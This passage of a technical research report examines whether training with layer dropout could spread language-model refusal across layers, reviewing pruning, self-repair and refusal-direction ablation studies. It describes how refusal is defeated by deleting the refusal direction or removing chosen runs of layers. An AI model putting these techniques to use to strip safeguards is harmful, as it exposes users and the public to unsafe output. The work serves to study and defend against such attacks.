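Halfway through, the stream already contains nearly all the information needed to recognise a harmful request, but the refusal direction there has little in common with the final one. A researcher looking for recognition would place safety in the first half of this model. A researcher looking for the final refusal direction would place it in the second half. (Some of the change in direction may come from the model gradually re-encoding everything in the stream, not only refusal.)

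If refusal does proceed in stages, backups at one stage won't protect another. Ten layers might each be able to recognise a request for a bomb recipe, but if only layer 20 can turn that recognition into a refusal, removing layer 20 still stops the model from refusing. Layer dropout would at least train every stage with some layers missing, because it skips layers throughout the model.

### Whether Llama-3.1-8B already has backups

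One argument that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is already redundant across layers is based on a variant of the ablation described above. Each of the 32 layers gets its own refusal direction, and the experimenter deletes each direction at its own layer. The model then answers nearly every harmful request. Deleting the direction at layer 12 has the strongest effect of any single-layer deletion, but refusal disappears just as completely when the experimenter leaves layer 12 alone and deletes the directions at the other 31 layers. According to this argument, refusal is redundant because no single layer is necessary for it.

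The conclusion doesn't follow, because refusal failed in both cases. Redundancy would mean that refusal survives a loss. Exempting layer 12 only shows that intervening at the other 31 layers was enough to stop refusal. The signal can pass layer 12 untouched, but the experimenter removes it at layer 13, before most of the remaining layers can use it.

Two hypothetical models, each with three layers, A, B and C, show why the test is inconclusive. The first refuses only if all three layers work, and the second refuses if any two work.

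| Layers disabled | Model that needs all three | Model that needs any two |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| A, B and C | Complies | Complies |
| A and C, with B exempt | Complies | Complies |
| B only | Complies | Refuses |

Only the second model has any redundancy, and disabling B alone distinguishes it from the first. Disabling everything, or everything except B, gives the same result in both models. The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does rule out the possibility that layer 12 can sustain refusal by itself while the direction is missing everywhere else.

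Deleting a direction at one layer is also different from skipping that layer. Deleting the direction from the residual stream after layer 12 removes everything that layers 1 to 12 wrote along it, while skipping layer 12 removes only what that layer would have added. Layer dropout prepares a model for skipped layers, so a test of redundancy should skip whole layers.

Such a test would first skip each of the 32 layers in turn, then each of the 496 pairs, and record the refusal gap, harmful compliance and some general ability such as maths. Two layers that back each other up would look unimportant until both were skipped. A result would count only if the model could still answer ordinary questions. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the test would take about 106,000 replies, which is easily feasible for a model of this size. Larger sets of layers would need a search for the most damaging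 combinations, because there are too many to try them all.

Existing experiments contain some hints of overlap between layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* copied each of RealSafe-R1-7B's seven feed-forward blocks separately and tested the results on the same 30 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The blocks restored 4, 7, 10, 7, 9, 5 and 5 refusals, a total of 47. Because there were only 30 requests, some must have been refused after more than one of the transplants. But on the larger set of 100 requests, the seven counts add up to at most 60, and copying all the blocks restored 61, so those results require no overlap.

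Zhao and colleagues found a similar hint when they switched off neurons in Llama-2-7B that predicted safety. The model gave harmful answers to 46.8% of requests when they did this in every layer, compared with 10.8% for the early group of layers alone, 8.0% for the middle group and 0.4% for the late group. The three separate figures add up to only 19.2%, as we would expect if the remaining groups could compensate when one was disrupted. However, the three groups contain only 21 of the 32 layers, so the other 11 may account for some of the difference.

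### General tolerance and self-repair

Models can lose many layers and still do well on some tests. Gromov, Tirumala et al. (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half the layers of some open models before scores on question-answering benchmarks fell substantially. He et al. (2026), in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, found the attention parts of layers easier to remove than the feed-forward parts.

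Question-answering benchmarks can understate the damage from removing layers, because a model often only has to pick one of a few options. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested small chat models on tasks that require longer and more exact output. Removing 2 of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct left it unable to call software tools correctly, which it had previously done 54% of the time. It kept 43% of its instruction-following score and 7% of its maths score.

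One reason for the tolerance is that later layers sometimes make up for a missing contribution, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. To detect it, researchers compare how much a layer contributes directly to the output with how much the output changes when they ablate the layer. Suppose layer 13 directly adds 2.0 to a model's score for some answer, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5. Later layers must have supplied the other 1.5, so layer 13 would look unimportant if researchers measured only the drop.

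Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect after ablating single attention heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from the normalisation step before the output, which rescales whatever is left in the residual stream, so not all self-repair involves dedicated backup components.

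Dropout during training does not explain these findings. McGrath and colleagues saw the Hydra effect in models trained without dropout, and the published training recipe for Llama-2, one of the models researchers have pruned, doesn't list layer dropout. Some tolerance of missing layers evidently develops without it. An experiment on layer dropout therefore needs an ordinary model as a control. Otherwise, researchers could attribute resilience to layer dropout that the model would have had anyway.

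General self-repair in a model doesn't guarantee that it can recover refusal. Removing layers tests this more fairly than deleting the refusal direction at every layer, because deleting the direction everywhere prevents later layers from compensating.

### What happens to refusal when layers go missing

Two studies from 2026 removed layers from small ordinary models and measured refusal, and their results seem to disagree. Dhoka and colleagues pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Azizi and colleagues, who removed layers from ordinary models as a comparison for their looped ones, found refusal unusually durable. With 2 of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89.4% of its refusal gap but only 62.5% of its ability to solve maths problems.

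Pruned models usually undergo "healing", a short round of fine-tuning that restores some of the lost performance. Healing cannot explain the disagreement, because neither set of figures includes it, but it can strongly affect refusal when it is applied. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After healing on a mixture without safety examples, the pruned version refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. Healing on a mixture with safety examples brought back the original model's over-refusal, and the pruned version refused 59% of harmless requests.

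The choice of metric explains part of the difference. The fall from 0.66–0.97 to 0.29–0.51 concerns unsafe requests alone, whereas the refusal gap also takes harmless requests into account. So does Dhoka and colleagues' main safety score, which is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. If $D$ is the refusal gap, this score is

$$b = \frac{\Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}] + 1 - \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}]}{2} = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

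A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of request scores 0.5. Dhoka and colleagues subtracted this chance level, leaving $D/2$, before calculating how much of the score each pruned model kept. Their corrected figures are therefore the share of the refusal gap that remained after pruning, the same quantity Azizi and colleagues used.

On this common scale, how much of the model was removed accounts for much of the remaining difference. In the table below, the rows with 1, 2 or 4 of 28 layers removed come from Azizi and colleagues, and the others from Dhoka and colleagues.

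| Model | Layers removed | Share removed | Refusal gap kept | Maths score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 of 28 | 4% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 of 28 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 of 28 | 7% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 of 28 | 7% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 13% | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 of 28 | 14% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
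| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 of 28 | 14% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 17% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 25% | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The two studies largely agree when their results are put on the same scale. Refusal outlasts maths in every row, and models with at least an eighth of their layers removed keep between 0.29 and 0.65 of the gap. Azizi and colleagues found the opposite order in looped models, where refusal fell before maths did.

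However, the refusal gap may decline more slowly than maths performance because refusing is easier, even if the model has no backup mechanism. A maths problem takes many correct steps, and one mistake spoils the answer, while a refusal can be a single stock sentence. Safety-relevant tasks as demanding as the maths problems would make a fairer comparison.

The figures are also hard to compare because models with missing layers can produce broken text. With 2 layers missing from Qwen3-1.7B, only 35% of its replies to harmful requests passed Azizi and colleagues' filter for repetitive text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which appears in both studies, refused 97.8% of harmful requests with 4 layers missing, but that rate covers only the 90 of its 260 replies that passed the filter. If none of the discarded replies was a refusal, the rate over all requests was 34%, which is within the range that Dhoka and colleagues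 reported for their pruned models. They counted a reply as a refusal if one of 27 phrases appeared near its start, so a garbled reply would usually have counted as a failure to refuse.

An automatic judge can misclassify replies even when they are readable. When Azizi and colleagues kept only a quarter of Qwen3-1.7B's layers, the model solved none of the maths problems, yet 81.5% of its replies to harmful requests passed the filter for readable text. Among the replies that passed, the judge classed 95.3% of those to harmful requests and 99.4% of those to harmless ones as refusals, so the model's refusal gap was close to zero.

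Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the pruned models gave real help when they failed to refuse. Azizi and colleagues measured harmful compliance and found little increase. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it never exceeded 1.1%, however many layers they removed. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing 2 layers raised it from 8.9% to 14.3% among readable replies but lowered it from 8.8% to 7.3% among all replies. These small models mostly became unable to answer anything before they stopped tending to refuse.

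By contrast, Zhao and colleagues got harmful answers to more than 91% of requests. Their models were larger, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and probably had more ability to spare. More importantly, they searched for a damaging run of layers separately for each request, whereas Azizi and colleagues made the same cut for all requests. Azizi and colleagues' experiment is closer to what happens when a company prunes a model to save money, because the company makes a single cut without looking for the one that best defeats refusal. Zhao and colleagues' search is closer to an attack by someone who has the weights. Li and Harris's result doesn't fit this explanation. They made a single fixed cut, deleting 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, and the model gave unsafe answers to most harmful requests. However, it could barely do maths after the cut, so much of that unsafe text may have been of little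 use.

When only a few layers are removed, layer dropout has little room to improve refusal on average. Qwen3-1.7B kept 98% of its refusal gap without one of its layers, so training it with layer dropout could improve that result very little. But that test removed only one layer, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that some layers matter far more than others. The most useful comparison would be the worst loss of refusal from removing any single layer or pair of layers, in models trained with and without layer dropout. Larger cuts weaken refusal more, which gives layer dropout more room to help, but the ordinary models in these studies could barely do maths after losing an eighth of their layers. Layer dropout would have to preserve general abilities as well as refusal for the resulting model to be useful.

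## How layer dropout works and why it could spread refusal

A short calculation shows why training with randomly missing layers should favour backups for refusal. It also suggests that moderate dropout would produce a few backups rather than spread refusal across the whole network, and that some kinds of damage would disable them all at once.

### The algorithm

Let $f_\ell(X_\ell)$ stand for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, from attention and the feed-forward part together. With layer dropout, the update during training is

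$$X_{\ell+1} = X_\ell + b_\ell\, f_\ell(X_\ell)$$

where $b_\ell$ is 1 with probability $p_\ell$, the layer's survival rate, and 0 otherwise. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random $b_\ell$ for every layer.
2. Run the examples through the layers that drew a 1. Where a layer drew a 0, pass the stream on unchanged.
3. Compute the loss on the answer, exactly as in ordinary training.
4. Work backwards through the layers that ran and adjust their weights to lower the loss. The skipped layers get no correction.
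5. Draw new values for the next step.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, dropped the same randomly chosen layers for every example in a batch. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, chose the layers separately for each example, so one example can lose layer 13 while the next one in the batch keeps it.

After training, all the layers run, so later layers receive larger additions on average than they adapted to. If a layer survives 80% of the time during training and adds 1.0 to some score whenever it runs, later layers adapt to an average of 0.8 but then receive 1.0 every time. Huang, Sun and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each layer's addition by its survival rate in the finished network. *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition* (2021) describes another solution, which is to divide the addition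 by the survival rate during training. The layer then adds 1.25 when it runs, which averages 1.0, and the finished network needs no adjustment. *Don't Drop Dropout* reports that the public code for LayerSkip and for an earlier method, LayerDrop, makes neither correction.

Dividing during training looks more convenient for safety training on an existing model, because multiplying afterwards would weaken every layer of a model that already worked at full strength. *Don't Drop Dropout* also found that dividing during training kept the best learning rate and batch size about the same across most drop rates, so a developer doesn't have to search for them again.

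But rescaling has a drawback when the aim is to survive damage. In the earlier example, four layers each add 0.3 to a "refuse" score and refusal needs 1.0, so losing one layer leaves the score too low, at 0.9. When training drops one of these layers, with a drop rate of 0.2 and rescaling, the other three add 0.375 each. The total is 1.125, so the model still refuses and the training error stays small. The remaining layers are not scaled up when someone actually removes a layer. Training without rescaling would expose the weakness, because dropping a layer would give the same score of 0.9 as removing it.

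### Stochastic depth, LayerDrop and LayerSkip

The three best-known versions differ mainly in which layers drop out most often, because they had different purposes.

Huang, Sun and colleagues wanted to train very deep image-recognition networks, some with more than a thousand layers. In such networks the correction signal fades on its way back to the early layers, and skipping layers shortens the path. They reasoned that early layers extract simple features that later layers need, so early layers should be present more reliably. Their survival rate falls in a straight line with depth:

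$$p_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}(1 - p_L)$$

They set $p_L$, the survival rate of the last layer, to 0.5. In a 32-layer transformer, layer 1 would then survive 98.4% of the time, layer 16 would survive 75% of the time, and layer 32 half the time. The average number of layers that run is the sum of the survival rates:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{32}\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{64}\right) = 32 - \frac{528}{64} = 23.75$$

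Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced LayerDrop in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. They wanted to train one transformer and later cut it to whatever size a user needed, without retraining. Any layer might be removed, so every layer has the same drop rate, which was 0.2 in most of their experiments. The drop rate that matches a cut from $N$ layers to $r$ layers is $1 - r/N$, or 0.25 for a cut from 32 to 24. Their networks tolerated deeper cuts than this formula implies, but they still recommended a rate of 0.5 for very small models. They usually made the cut by removing every other layer.

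LayerSkip aims at early exit. Its designers wanted easy tokens to need only the first part of the network, so they made the model rely less on later layers. The drop rate is zero in the first layer and rises exponentially to a maximum, usually 0.1 or 0.2, in the last:

$$q_\ell = q_{\max}\left(2^{(\ell-1)/(L-1)} - 1\right)$$

The table applies each schedule to a 32-layer model.

| Drop rate | Layer 1 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 32 | Average layers running | Examples that use all 32 layers |
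|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic depth, falling to 0.5 survival | 1.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 50% | 23.75 | 1 in 26,000 |
| LayerDrop, 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25.6 | 1 in 1,300 |
| LayerSkip, maximum 0.2 | 0% | 4.5% | 10.6% | 20% | 29.2 | 1 in 21 |

Under the first two schedules, the complete network almost never runs during training. Huang, Sun and colleagues describe the result as an implicit ensemble of $2^L$ networks of different depths that share their weights, with one trained at each step.

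LayerSkip also has an early-exit loss. Normally the output step reads the stream only after the last layer. LayerSkip also applies it after intermediate layers, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the losses at all these exits, with more weight on later ones. In the version for the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, the exit after layer 16 has about a fifth of the weight of the final output when both are active. Computing every exit at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so that version activates only every eighth layer's exit and rotates the selection from step to step.

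An early-exit loss applied to refusal examples would train the first 16 layers to refuse without the last 16. Dropping layers independently at a rate of 0.2 would drop all of the last 16 at once in only about one in 150 billion examples. However, a model could refuse at every exit from layer 16 onwards and still depend entirely on layer 10, because layer 10 runs before all of those exits.

Drop rates can also change during training, but the advice on how to change them conflicts. LayerSkip raises them gradually when pretraining from scratch and holds them constant in fine-tuning, whereas *Don't Drop Dropout* recommends starting high and reducing them. Both recommend dropping later layers more often. *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth* (2021) says there are no principled guidelines for choosing the rates. All of this advice concerns accuracy, speed and training cost, so it doesn't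 establish which schedule would best protect refusal.

### A toy model of refusal under dropout

*Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic depth tolerate skipped layers after deployment. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, apply the same reasoning to refusal, but drop attention heads instead of layers. The drop rate and the loss affect how strongly dropout encourages backups and how far it would spread refusal.

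The toy model that follows is a made-up simplification for whole layers, not a published result, although mathematical studies of dropout in simpler networks supply its ingredients. Let the refusal margin $M$ be the amount by which a model's score for refusing a harmful request exceeds its score for complying. Each layer contributes a fixed amount, so $M = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_L$. Every layer drops out independently with probability $q$, and training multiplies the surviving contributions by $1/(1-q)$. The margin then averages $M$ but varies between examples, with variance

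$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} c_\ell^2$$

For $q = 0.2$, the fraction in front is 0.25. If one layer carries the whole margin, the variance is $0.25M^2$. If 32 layers share it equally, the variance is $0.0078M^2$. The standard deviation is half the margin in the first case and 9% of it in the second.

Under squared error, where training pulls the margin towards a fixed target, this variance adds directly to the average loss. The variance is smallest when every layer contributes equally, so the pressure to spread refusal continues until they do. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) derives a term of the same form for dropout in a network's last hidden layer. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves the related result that dropout tends to equalise the sizes of the hidden units' weights in linear networks with one hidden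 layer.

Language models don't train on squared error, however. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer. For a single choice between refusing and complying, that is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m})$$

where $m$ is the margin on that example. It is close to zero for any large margin, so most of the variation stops mattering once the model is confident. What remains is the case where every layer that contributes to refusal drops out together. The margin is then 0, the model is as likely to comply as to refuse, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

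Call the contributing layers carriers. If $k$ carriers share a very large margin equally, all of them are missing with probability $q^k$, and the average loss is about

$$q^k \log 2$$

In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) proved that for linear classifiers with a single carrier, the dropout penalty levels off at $q \log 2$ as the carrier's weight grows. The table gives the values for $q = 0.2$ and the loss at a smaller margin of 8, where the intact model is about 3,000 times as likely to refuse as not to.

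| Carriers | Variance of the margin | Loss, very large margin | Loss, margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25M^2$ | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 2 | $0.125M^2$ | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| 3 | $0.083M^2$ | 0.0055 | 0.0094 |
| 4 | $0.063M^2$ | 0.0011 | 0.0044 |
| 32 | $0.0078M^2$ | practically 0 | 0.0004 |

Without dropout, the loss at a margin of 8 would be 0.0003 in every row, so training would not favour any row. With dropout, going from one carrier to four lowers the loss by 0.134, but going from four to 32 lowers it by only another 0.004. Everything else the layers have to learn could easily outweigh a gain that small. Moderate dropout therefore favours a few carriers over all 32.

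Higher drop rates favour more carriers. When the margin is very large, bringing the remaining loss below 0.001 takes three carriers if $q$ is 0.1, five if it is 0.2 and ten if it is 0.5. But at 0.5, a 32-layer model would train with only 16 layers on average, which may greatly reduce its general ability.

The toy model also shows how dropout could restore the training signal for a second mechanism, a signal that nearly vanishes once a model refuses reliably. If one layer carries a margin of 8, the loss would fall at a rate of 0.0003 per unit of margin added by another layer without dropout, and 0.1 with it, which is about 300 times faster. The rate with dropout drops to 0.022 once two layers share the margin equally, and to 0.008 with three.

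A common approximation misses most of this effect. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, estimate the penalty from dropout as half the variance times $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to one of the two answers. For one carrier with a margin of 8, their formula gives 0.0027, but the true penalty is 0.138. They note that it underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions, and *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) traces the problem to a series expansion that does not converge. Anyone who relied on the approximation would conclude that dropout does little to make a confident model build backups.

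Layers that work against refusal can greatly increase the average loss under layer dropout. A single layer that contributes 4 to refusal has the same total effect as a pair that contribute 8 and −4, but if the first layer of the pair drops out and the second survives, the second pushes the model firmly towards complying. At a drop rate of 0.2, the average loss is 0.14 for the single layer and 0.83 for the pair. Helmbold and Long proved that a penalty of this kind grows without limit as opposing contributions grow. Layer dropout should therefore discourage layers from opposing refusal on harmful requests. It would do less to discourage the refusal-suppressing heads found in reasoning models when they share a layer with heads that promote refusal, because both drop out together.

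In a real network, contributions aren't fixed, because skipping layer 5 changes what every later layer receives and therefore what it adds. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the dropout penalty in deep networks can be negative and often doesn't rise steadily with the drop rate. The toy model gives a reason to expect some spreading, but its figures are not predictions for any actual model.

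### Three ways the argument can fail

All the carriers may depend on one detector. Suppose layer 6 detects harmful requests, and layers 12, 18 and 24 each turn its signal into a push towards refusing. The toy model would treat these as three carriers, but refusal fails whenever layer 6 is dropped. Under a uniform drop rate of 0.2, the loss cannot fall below $0.2 \times \log 2 = 0.139$, however many later layers use the signal, so training favours a second detector. On LayerSkip's schedule with a maximum of 0.2, layer 6 is dropped only 2.4% of the time. The minimum loss is then 0.016, and training favours a second detector about an eighth as strongly.

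Even if a second detector develops, it may respond to the same thing as the first. Every ordinary training example of a harmful request contains telltale wording, whichever layers are dropped, so both detectors could learn to rely on it. A jailbreak that disguises the wording would then get past both. Zhang and Xu offer some evidence that dropout encourages this kind of duplication. In their experiments, dropout aligned neurons' input weights along a few shared directions, even under conditions where ordinary training did not. Neurons with aligned input weights respond to the same patterns. However, these experiments dropped single neurons, and dropping whole transformer layers may have a different effect.

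Redundancy across layers also offers no protection against deleting a direction from the residual stream if every layer writes along that direction. The training loss depends on the total push towards refusing, so it is the same whether five layers write along one direction or five. A single direction may well be easier to learn, because the later layers and output step of a safety-trained model already respond to it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that deleting the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal. By then every backup layer has already written its contribution, so having more layers write along that direction would make no difference. Layer dropout never trains the model to refuse without that direction. To do that, a developer would have to remove the direction during training, which is a different method.

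The remaining weakness is that random drops rarely produce the combination an attacker would choose. With four carriers and a drop rate of 0.2, all four are dropped together in one example out of 625. A training set with 5,000 harmful requests, like Coalson and Hong's, would include that case about eight times per pass. With eight carriers, all eight would be dropped together only about once in 78 passes, so the model would get almost no training in refusing without them.

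Losing several neighbouring layers at once is a particular concern. Fan and colleagues found that a network trained with LayerDrop coped well when they removed every other layer, but that removing consecutive layers was harmful, especially the first or last half of the network. At a drop rate of 0.2, training drops a given run of eight layers about once in 390,000 examples. Choosing the dropped layers less randomly might help. For instance, a developer could draw eight sets of layers to drop for each example and train with the set that raises the loss most. The chance that at least one set includes all four carriers would be 1.3%, about eight times higher than with a single draw, but each example would also need eight trial runs.

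### Choices for safety training

**Whether to drop layers on harmful examples only or on all examples.** Dropping layers only on harmful requests would spare some general ability from disruption, but the model could still learn the shortcut mentioned earlier, of refusing whenever layers are missing. A constant push of 3 towards refusing, stored somewhere that dropout never removes, such as the output step, would lower the loss on a harmful request with all its carriers missing from 0.69 to 0.05. The other layers could learn to cancel this push on harmless requests, which would always pass through the intact network. Dropping layers on harmless requests too discourages the shortcut, because the same push raises the loss to 3.05 on a harmless request whose cancelling layers are missing. Harmful and harmless examples should therefore lose layers at the same rates.

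**Pretraining or fine-tuning.** A model pretrained with layer dropout would already function with layers missing when safety training began. But most developers of safety methods start from a finished model and cannot afford to repeat its pretraining. If they introduce dropout only in fine-tuning, much of the early training may go into getting the model to produce coherent text with layers missing.

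LayerSkip shows that developers can add layer dropout to an existing model, but it usually used far more data than safety training does. It continued the pretraining of Llama 2 models on 52 billion tokens and fine-tuned Llama 1 on 5.2 billion tokens of code. By comparison, Coalson and Hong's 9,700 examples would total about 3 million tokens if each were 300 tokens long. LayerSkip also fine-tuned a 24-layer model on the narrow task of turning requests into structured commands, so less data may be enough for some purposes.

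Layer dropout during pretraining probably won't be enough by itself to spread refusal across layers. Models learn most of their refusal behaviour at the end of training, when a schedule that lowers drop rates over time, as *Don't Drop Dropout* recommends, would have little dropout left. If safety training ran with every layer present, it could concentrate refusal in one layer, even in a network whose other abilities had backups. Fan and colleagues kept LayerDrop on when they fine-tuned models they had pretrained with it. Similarly, the most promising approach for refusal is probably to continue pretraining on general text with layer dropout, then run safety training at the same drop rates.

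Dropping mostly late layers, rather than all layers uniformly, protects general ability but is badly suited to spreading refusal. On LayerSkip's schedule with a maximum dropout rate of 0.2, a 32-layer model would drop layers 8 to 11, which *Localizing Safety Alignment* singled out, only 3–6% of the time. It would drop layer 2, which Zhao and colleagues found most critical in Llama-2-7B, less than 0.5% of the time.

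Schedules that drop later layers more often could concentrate refusal, because the model can lower its loss by moving refusal to a layer that seldom drops out as well as by building backups. On the stochastic depth schedule, a single carrier leaves a loss of 0.347 in layer 32 but only 0.011 in layer 1. Moving everything to layer 1 would achieve about as much as three carriers under uniform dropout at 0.2. On LayerSkip's schedule, layer 1 never drops out, so one carrier there would leave no loss from dropout. A real first layer probably can't recognise a harmful request alone, but the same incentive would favour the earliest layer that can.

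A uniform rate removes that incentive but disrupts the layers the model needs most. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) summarises earlier findings that middle layers tolerate removal best. Early layers turn tokens into more meaningful features, and late layers turn those features back into tokens. A developer could compromise by exempting the first and last few layers and using a uniform rate for the rest. Refusal might then concentrate in the exempt layers, so the developer would need to remove each of those after training and check that the model still refuses.

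## What layer dropout has gained and cost so far

The main experiments with layer dropout show how much it helps a network tolerate missing layers, and how much it reduces performance when all the layers are present. They did not measure refusal.

### Gains in accuracy on small datasets

Huang, Sun and colleagues used layer dropout to train a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with survival rates that fell to 0.5 in the last layer. Its error rate was 5.25%, against 6.41% for the same network without layer dropout, and training took about 15 hours instead of 21. Layer dropout reduced the error more in a 1,202-layer network, from 6.67% to 4.91%.

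On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the advantage disappeared. After 120 passes over the data, a 152-layer network had an error rate of 21.98% with layer dropout and 21.78% without. Later designers of image networks used less layer dropout as their datasets grew. Elhoushi and colleagues note in the LayerSkip paper that the ConvNeXt networks had drop rates of up to 0.5 on ImageNet but no more than 0.2 on a larger version of the dataset.

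Language models show a similar pattern. Fan and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text with a drop rate of 0.2. Layer dropout lowered its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 18.3, and a 40-layer version reached 17.7. Layer dropout made almost no difference to RoBERTa, a 24-layer model trained on far more text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 90.1% with layer dropout and 90.2% without it.

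*No Train No Gain* (2023) offers an explanation from its experiments, where layer dropping helped by preventing overfitting. A model overfits when it memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns, which is a risk when it sees the same text many times. An earlier study that reported benefits from layer dropping trained its model on the same text 186 times, whereas developers of the largest language models usually train on theirs once.

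### Tolerance of missing layers

Fan and colleagues' 16-layer model still worked after they removed every other layer, with a perplexity of 20.78 on validation text. Training the 8-layer version further lowered this only to 20.56. They also cut a 12-layer RoBERTa model to 6 layers and fine-tuned it for each test. It scored 82.9% on the sentence test, slightly above the 82.3% of a 6-layer model trained from scratch. The advantage was less consistent at 3 layers, where the pruned model did worse on two of the four tests.

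LayerSkip made a much larger difference to early exit. When Llama 2 7B produced its output after layer 16 of 32, LayerSkip training reduced its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1,900 to 8.12, compared with 4.3 at full depth. Longer answers remained difficult at half depth, where accuracy on open-ended trivia questions rose from 0.6% to 11.8%, compared with 56.8% for the full model.

These results don't isolate the effect of layer dropout, because the training also included an early-exit loss. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, perplexity at the middle layer rose sharply during training. The early-exit loss prevented this rise, while layer dropout alone only reduced it.

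*Don't Drop Dropout* gives cleaner evidence because Elhoushi and colleagues trained without an early-exit loss. Models trained without layer dropout got much worse when they exited even one layer early or skipped intermediate layers, while models trained with it got worse gradually and tolerated more at higher average drop rates. But the tolerance depended on how the drops were distributed across layers during training. Dropping only every other layer prepared a model best for skipping scattered layers and did nothing for early exit. Higher rates in later layers helped more with early exit and less with skipping. Backups for refusal could be just as specific to the drops used in training, so a developer should test kinds of damage that training did not include.

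*One Model, Many Depths* (2026) shows the trade-off between full-depth accuracy and tolerance of missing layers. It uses a 12-layer image-classification transformer to compare LayerDrop with a method that pushes successive layers to make similar updates.

| Layers removed | Ordinary training | LayerDrop | Similar updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 87.36% | 84.29% |
| 1 | not reported | 85.82% | 84.29% |
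| 2 | not reported | 84.61% | 83.32% |
| 3 | not reported | 82.45% | 82.03% |
| 4 | not reported | 78.52% | 81.67% |

LayerDrop lowered the complete network's accuracy by about one point, while the method that makes layers' updates similar lowered it by about four. But when a third of the layers were missing, the network with similar updates lost only 2.6 points, compared with 8.8 for the LayerDrop network.

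### Hostile and misleading inputs

These experiments tested damaged networks on ordinary inputs, and success there doesn't imply that an undamaged network will resist a hostile input such as a jailbreak.

There is little direct evidence on whether layer dropout helps models tolerate hostile inputs. The closest experiment is in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026). It tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a LayerSkip version of each by giving them worked examples with wrong labels and then having them classify new text. On most of the datasets, answers from intermediate layers were more accurate than those from the last layer, because the later layers followed the misleading examples.

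Wynn and colleagues turned this into a safeguard. The model answers at the first layer in the second half of the network where the confidence of its prediction passes a threshold. If no layer passes, the model answers without the examples. The safeguard kept the average harm from bad examples within the chosen limit in both the ordinary and the LayerSkip models, so the protection came from exiting early, not from training with layer dropout. It also limits only average harm, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. The benefit of exiting early doesn't obviously carry over to refusal, since Li and Harris found that skipping layers made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less safe.

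Evidence on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is also indirect. Wynn and colleagues ruled out exits in the first half of the network because early layers were often confident in wrong answers. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) examined a technique that runs a model many times with ordinary dropout on and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. Ordinary dropout switches off individual numbers inside layers rather than whole layers. At a rate of 0.1, which is typical in training, 10 of 19 small models became less accurate. The worst-affected model fell from 73.5% to 49.7% on true-or-false questions, which is no better than guessing.

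With heavy dropout, accuracy fell by 27 points on factual questions but by only 1 point on reasoning questions. This is poor evidence that reasoning is robust, because even with light dropout, four of the five best models scored between 46% and 54% on the reasoning questions and so had little accuracy to lose. The experiment tested random noise inside the models, not hostile inputs.

### Costs in large language models

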